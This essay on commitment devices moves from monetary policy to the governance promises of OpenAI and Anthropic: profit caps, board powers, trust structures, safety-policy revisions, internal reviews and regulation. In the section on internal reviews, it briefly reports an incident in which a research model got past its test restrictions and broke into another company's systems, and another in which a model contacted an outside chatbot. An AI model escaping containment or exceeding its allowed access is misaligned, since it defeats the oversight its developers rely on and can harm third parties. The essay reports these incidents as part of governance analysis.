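A commitment also binds people when breaking it would be right. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate every year. Such a rule leaves too little money in the economy whenever people suddenly want to hold more cash, as a post on the blog Uneasy Money discusses. During the Great Depression, many governments had promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed price, which prevented them from creating money to fight the slump. Countries that abandoned the promise earlier, as Britain did in 1931, generally recovered sooner than those that kept it longer, as France did until 1936.

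In the Barro-Gordon model, a binding promise can leave people worse off than letting the bank choose freely. Suppose extra jobs have no special value in nine years out of ten, so b is 0, but a financial crisis raises b to 10 in the other year. People agree wages before they know which kind of year is coming. A free bank creates no inflation in ordinary years and 10% in a crisis, so people expect 1% on average. The loss is 0 in an ordinary year and ½ × 100 − 10 × (10 − 1), or −40, in a crisis. That is an average gain of 4 a year, compared with 0 under a binding promise of zero inflation. Flexibility does better here because the temptation is usually absent and the crisis is severe.

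People can make the opposite mistake and choose a commitment too weak to help. The economist Anett John offered people in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits and let them choose the penalty for missing them. Of those who accepted, 55% defaulted and paid the penalty. Many seem to have chosen a penalty too small to change their behaviour, so they paid it and got little benefit from the commitment.

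An escape clause can make a commitment less dangerous. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government can do better by appointing a central bank governor who strongly dislikes inflation and keeping the power to overrule them, provided that using this power does the government substantial harm. The government will then use it only in a real crisis. But somebody has to decide whether the crisis is real. The savings account that Ashraf and her colleagues tested let customers withdraw early for a medical emergency or a death in the family if they brought a hospital bill or a death certificate, which a customer who merely wanted the money couldn't easily produce.

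## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies that tried to bind themselves

If a commitment has an escape clause, someone has to judge whether circumstances have really changed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival AI system Claude, have mostly kept that judgment for themselves. The founders of both companies feared that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and that a business chasing profit would build it carelessly. They didn't want to rely only on their own good intentions, so they wrote limits into charters, share agreements and published policies.

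### OpenAI's charity and its profit cap

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The attorneys general of Delaware, where it had registered, and California, where it operated, could sue if it misused its assets, but members of the public generally couldn't. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million, far less than it needed for computers.

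In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could keep up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The cap was easy to promise at the time because it mattered only if OpenAI became extremely successful. Once that looked likely, the cap stood to cost investors a lot of money. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years.

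Much of the profit cap's benefit came before anyone had to honor it, as with a central bank's promise of zero inflation. The cap reassured staff and the public in 2019, but by the time it might have limited anyone's profits, OpenAI needed new investors more than it needed that reassurance.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On paper, the strongest check on OpenAI was its nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

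Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but other people supplied the money, the computers and the work. The directors' explanation was vague, so employees who might have supported them couldn't tell what Altman had done, just as citizens find it hard to resist a president who has stayed "too long" when no end date is set. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had published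 this at once, the outcome might have been the same, but the staff would have had something to judge.

The employees may also have been right. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair and published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check the findings.

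### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. Investors made the existing structure expensive to keep, because a $40 billion funding round agreed in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

The two attorneys general objected to parts of the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. When it completed the restructuring that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The profit cap disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

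- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

These conditions are stronger than anything OpenAI had promised on its own, because officials with no shares in the company can take it to court. But they first have to find out that something is wrong. The foundation's board and the company's board also shared all but one of their directors at the start, so the directors supervising the company were mostly its own.

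Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce the original promise by suing in 2024. He claimed that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable for most disputes, but they work poorly when a company abandons a promise gradually over several years.

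Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he had selfish reasons to sue. Hume would have expected a rival to be a more energetic enforcer than a disinterested citizen, though a rival may also settle for something that helps only itself.

| OpenAI's promise | Who could enforce it | What it cost to keep | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without needing to make money (2015) | Two attorneys general | Most of the money it could raise | OpenAI took investors from 2019 |
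| Stop competing and help a careful rival that is close to human-level AI (2018) | Nobody outside OpenAI | Potentially the whole business | OpenAI has not invoked it |
| Cap investors' returns (2019) | The nonprofit's board | Up to half of a $40 billion funding round | OpenAI dropped it in 2025 |
| Let the nonprofit's board dismiss the chief executive | The board | Most of the staff | The board used it in 2023 and gave way within five days |
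| Give a new safety team a fifth of the computing power secured by 2023 | Nobody outside OpenAI | Computers for other work | OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024; Fortune reported that it never got the full share |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | Two attorneys general | A simpler structure that investors preferred | Survived in 2025, with conditions |

The one promise in the table that clearly survived pressure from investors is also one that outside officials insisted on.

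### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Several people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation from the start, and in 2023 they added a trust run by trustees with no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, which at first let it choose one of five directors. It was due to choose two and later three, a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says there are five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees elect their own successors.

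A trustee can annoy Anthropic's management without losing money or shares, unlike the auditors whom Gujarat's polluters hired. But the trust's power is indirect. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, so they can change a decision they dislike only by finding directors who will overrule or replace the managers.

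The founders called the arrangement an experiment, and the original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That is sensible if the trustees are incompetent, but it also makes the trust weakest when nearly all the shareholders want the same thing, which is most likely when a great deal of money is at stake.

### A policy that Anthropic could revise

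Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It divided models into levels of danger and committed the company to suitable safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so no outsider could hold the company to the original wording.

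EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists the early revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic moved to qualitative descriptions of the danger thresholds, which are harder for an outsider to apply than a number. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the kinds of insider that its third-level security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

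Anthropic seems to have loosened a requirement just before it had to meet it. But it also applied the stricter level as a precaution, before it had established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it, when a company that only wanted to avoid inconvenience could have waited for proof.

The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic separated the steps it would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to have outsiders review some of those reports.

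The new policy is more legible in one way, since the reports give outsiders more to read, but it is a weaker precommitment. The 2023 version mentioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a catastrophic AI. Under the 2026 version, ordinary competition is enough reason to continue, and an AI company nearly always has a competitor it can cite.

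### What the share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company had created five kinds of share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that it put only one of them on sale. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

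| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

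Public investors can't outvote the founders, because the founders keep 50.1% of the votes even if Anthropic issues more stock. This protects the company's mission from shareholders who care only about profit, as long as the founders care about the mission. Popular AI reports that if a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

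Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can still override the trust after the offering. The same kinds of people defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but they had to threaten to resign, whereas at Anthropic they can use their votes. This will reassure people who think OpenAI's directors made a foolish mistake, but people who think the directors were right will see the same problem at Anthropic.

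The founders' control also has no fixed end. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, which could take decades. He also says the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The safety researcher Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. Anthropic has since announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has joined. He knows a great deal about institutions that must resist short-term pressure, but that doesn't mean he can spot a dangerous model.

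Listing Anthropic's shares strengthened one outside check. In Delaware, shareholders can sue if directors fail to weigh a public benefit corporation's purpose, but they normally need to own 2% of the shares, which for Anthropic would be worth tens of billions of dollars. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance their duties. People harmed by the company's AI can't bring one unless they own shares.

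Mowshowitz found that the prospectus made the limits of Anthropic's scaling policy clearer, though the offering did not change the policy. Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators, but that any slowdown had to be industry-wide. It also described using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and warned that it could lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. A promise by managers to slow that work would therefore hurt the people who had just bought shares.

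### Reviews inside the companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its current rules for releasing a model. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of an earlier version, supported the board's power to overrule management but objected that no group had a veto. It proposed letting any of the four groups involved stop a risky release.

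Suppose each of the four groups has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous model, independently of the others. One group deciding alone would stop half of the dangerous releases, while four groups that can each veto a release would stop 94%. Four vetoes would also block more safe models. If each group wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, together they would block 34%. In practice the groups would share information and blind spots, so both the 94% and the 34% would be lower.

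OpenAI described its updated procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The update followed an incident in July, when a research model got past its restrictions during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The reviewers consider both the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. Outsiders also test its most capable models before release.

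OpenAI would like these reviews to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it couldn't yet make them as rigorous for AI. Even a rigorous safety case would cover only dangers that somebody had thought of, so Dai's illegible problems would remain.

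The reviews have already held up OpenAI's work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a model reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development, and predicts slower releases. These are real sacrifices, but OpenAI made them after a public embarrassment, when doing nothing would also have hurt the company.

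Most of the people who make these decisions still work for OpenAI. For example, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Medical editors were in a similar position when they decided whether to print complaints about their own journals.

### Outsiders with desks in the building

Both companies have begun to let outside researchers work on their premises. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in September 2026. OpenAI started a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

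An assessor working inside a company can ask awkward questions and see work that would never appear in a report, which makes flaws harder to hide. FTX's auditors either lacked comparable access or didn't use it. But OpenAI chose its assessors and can end the pilot. The assessors don't yet have the random assignment, central funding or backchecks that Gujarat's auditors had under the new system, although their reputations for independence give them a reason to be honest that Gujarat's auditors seem to have lacked.

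Even an honest assessor that has spent months gaining access to a company will think carefully before publishing something that might end that access. A fairer test of the arrangement would be whether the company invites back an assessor who has criticised it severely.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic danger. If they change the framework significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

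Like registering a medical trial, publishing a framework lets outsiders compare what a company planned with what it did. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law therefore relies much more on embarrassing companies than on fining them. It doesn't require an independent audit.

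European rules go further. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. An accompanying code of practice calls for independent outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

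OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to meet these two sets of rules. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. This seems to leave the company with one set of promises that regulators can enforce and a stricter set that it can change when it likes.

The American federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let officials test their models. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which officials may examine a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The White House then declined to publish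 the framework it would use, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). If the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company met it or whether officials applied it fairly, though secrecy may be justified for tests that could teach people to build weapons.

In late September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

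### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the strongest calls for compulsory checks come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's employees defeated the board's attempt to restrain the chief executive in 2023 by threatening to resign, so it matters whether employees would now support a slowdown. Signing a letter to the government is much less risky than threatening to resign, so the letter doesn't show that they would support one if it put their jobs at risk.

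In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules for pacing the most advanced models. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, a promise that nobody outside the company can enforce.

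OpenAI similarly says it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and it has supported California bills on independent assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

An example shows why a company might support a law but refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two companies neither gain nor lose anything if both slow down. If both race, each loses 5 from the added danger. If only one races, each still loses 5, but the racer also takes 3 from the other company's business.

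| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets −2 |
| **A races** | A gets −2, B gets −8 | A gets −5, B gets −5 |

Each company wants to slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will too. Now suppose that racing alone takes 6 from the other company instead of 3. Each will then race whatever the other does, so it would break any voluntary agreement, but both still prefer a law that slows them both. A company's support for a law therefore doesn't show whether it would keep a promise without one, though it does suggest that a law could work even with companies that wouldn't keep such a promise.

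Critics suspect self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep rivals out, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *National Review*, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) favours regulation but objects to letting the industry design it, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

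Sacks and Karpf identify a real conflict of interest. A speed limit can preserve the leader's advantage, and a company with $117 billion can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can. But a proposal can benefit both its author and the public, and Amodei's would also delay Anthropic's own models. The charge of capture is strongest against rules that the companies write and enforce themselves, and much weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models and let an independent agency choose the evaluators.

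### Broken promises or changed facts

One reading of this history is that the commitments failed once they became hard to keep. OpenAI dropped the profit cap when investors' money depended on restructuring, and the board's power to dismiss Altman failed the first time it was used against the wishes of staff and investors. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement days before a release and gave up its promise to pause when competition was fierce. On this reading, the founders may have been sincere, like Gerardo Machado when he promised to serve only one term.

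The companies' defenders say that they revised their commitments because the facts changed. In 2015 few people knew that advanced AI would need computers costing tens of billions of dollars, more than any charity could have raised. Anthropic's 2023 policy was partly a model for others to copy, and Anthropic hoped that governments would soon require something similar. When governments didn't, a company that paused would have lost customers to less careful competitors. A rule that its makers can never correct may do as much harm as the gold standard did in the 1930s.

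What a company does when a stricter rule would hurt it is the most useful evidence of whether it honestly follows the facts or abandons costly promises. The number of revisions doesn't settle the question. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company that abandons costly promises weakens 90% of the rules it revises under pressure and tightens 10%, while one that honestly follows the facts weakens 60% and tightens 40%. Three weakened rules in a row would favour the first explanation by (0.9/0.6)³, or about 3.4 to 1. A single tightened rule would favour the second by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1, which more than offsets the three weakened ones.

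Several other observations would help:

- **Timing.** A company responding to facts should revise its rules when the facts change, which will often be months before a rule threatens a release or a funding round.
- **Foreseeability.** A reason that the company knew about when it made the promise is a poor reason for breaking it.
- **Replacement.** A company that still wants the protection should offer something of similar strength, preferably something that outsiders can enforce.
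- **Who agrees.** Trustees, former staff and outside assessors who gain nothing from the change should find the reasons convincing after seeing the evidence.

By these standards, OpenAI's removal of the profit cap fits the first reading fairly well. The rising cost of computers was a genuine surprise, but it only explains why OpenAI needed investors, and the cap had been designed to attract them. The terms investors could demand were mainly what changed in 2025. The conditions set by the attorneys general partly replace the cap, but OpenAI accepted them in negotiations with officials who could have blocked the plan.

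Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Its founders knew in 2023 that they would have competitors, which counts against the reason they gave for dropping the pause. But they couldn't have been sure that governments would do so little. Anthropic has since accepted embedded evaluators and asked for a law that would bind it. However, the evaluators haven't stopped anything and the law has little support in Washington, so neither has required much sacrifice so far. Seeing whether Anthropic delays a valuable release when an outside assessor objects to it would be better evidence.
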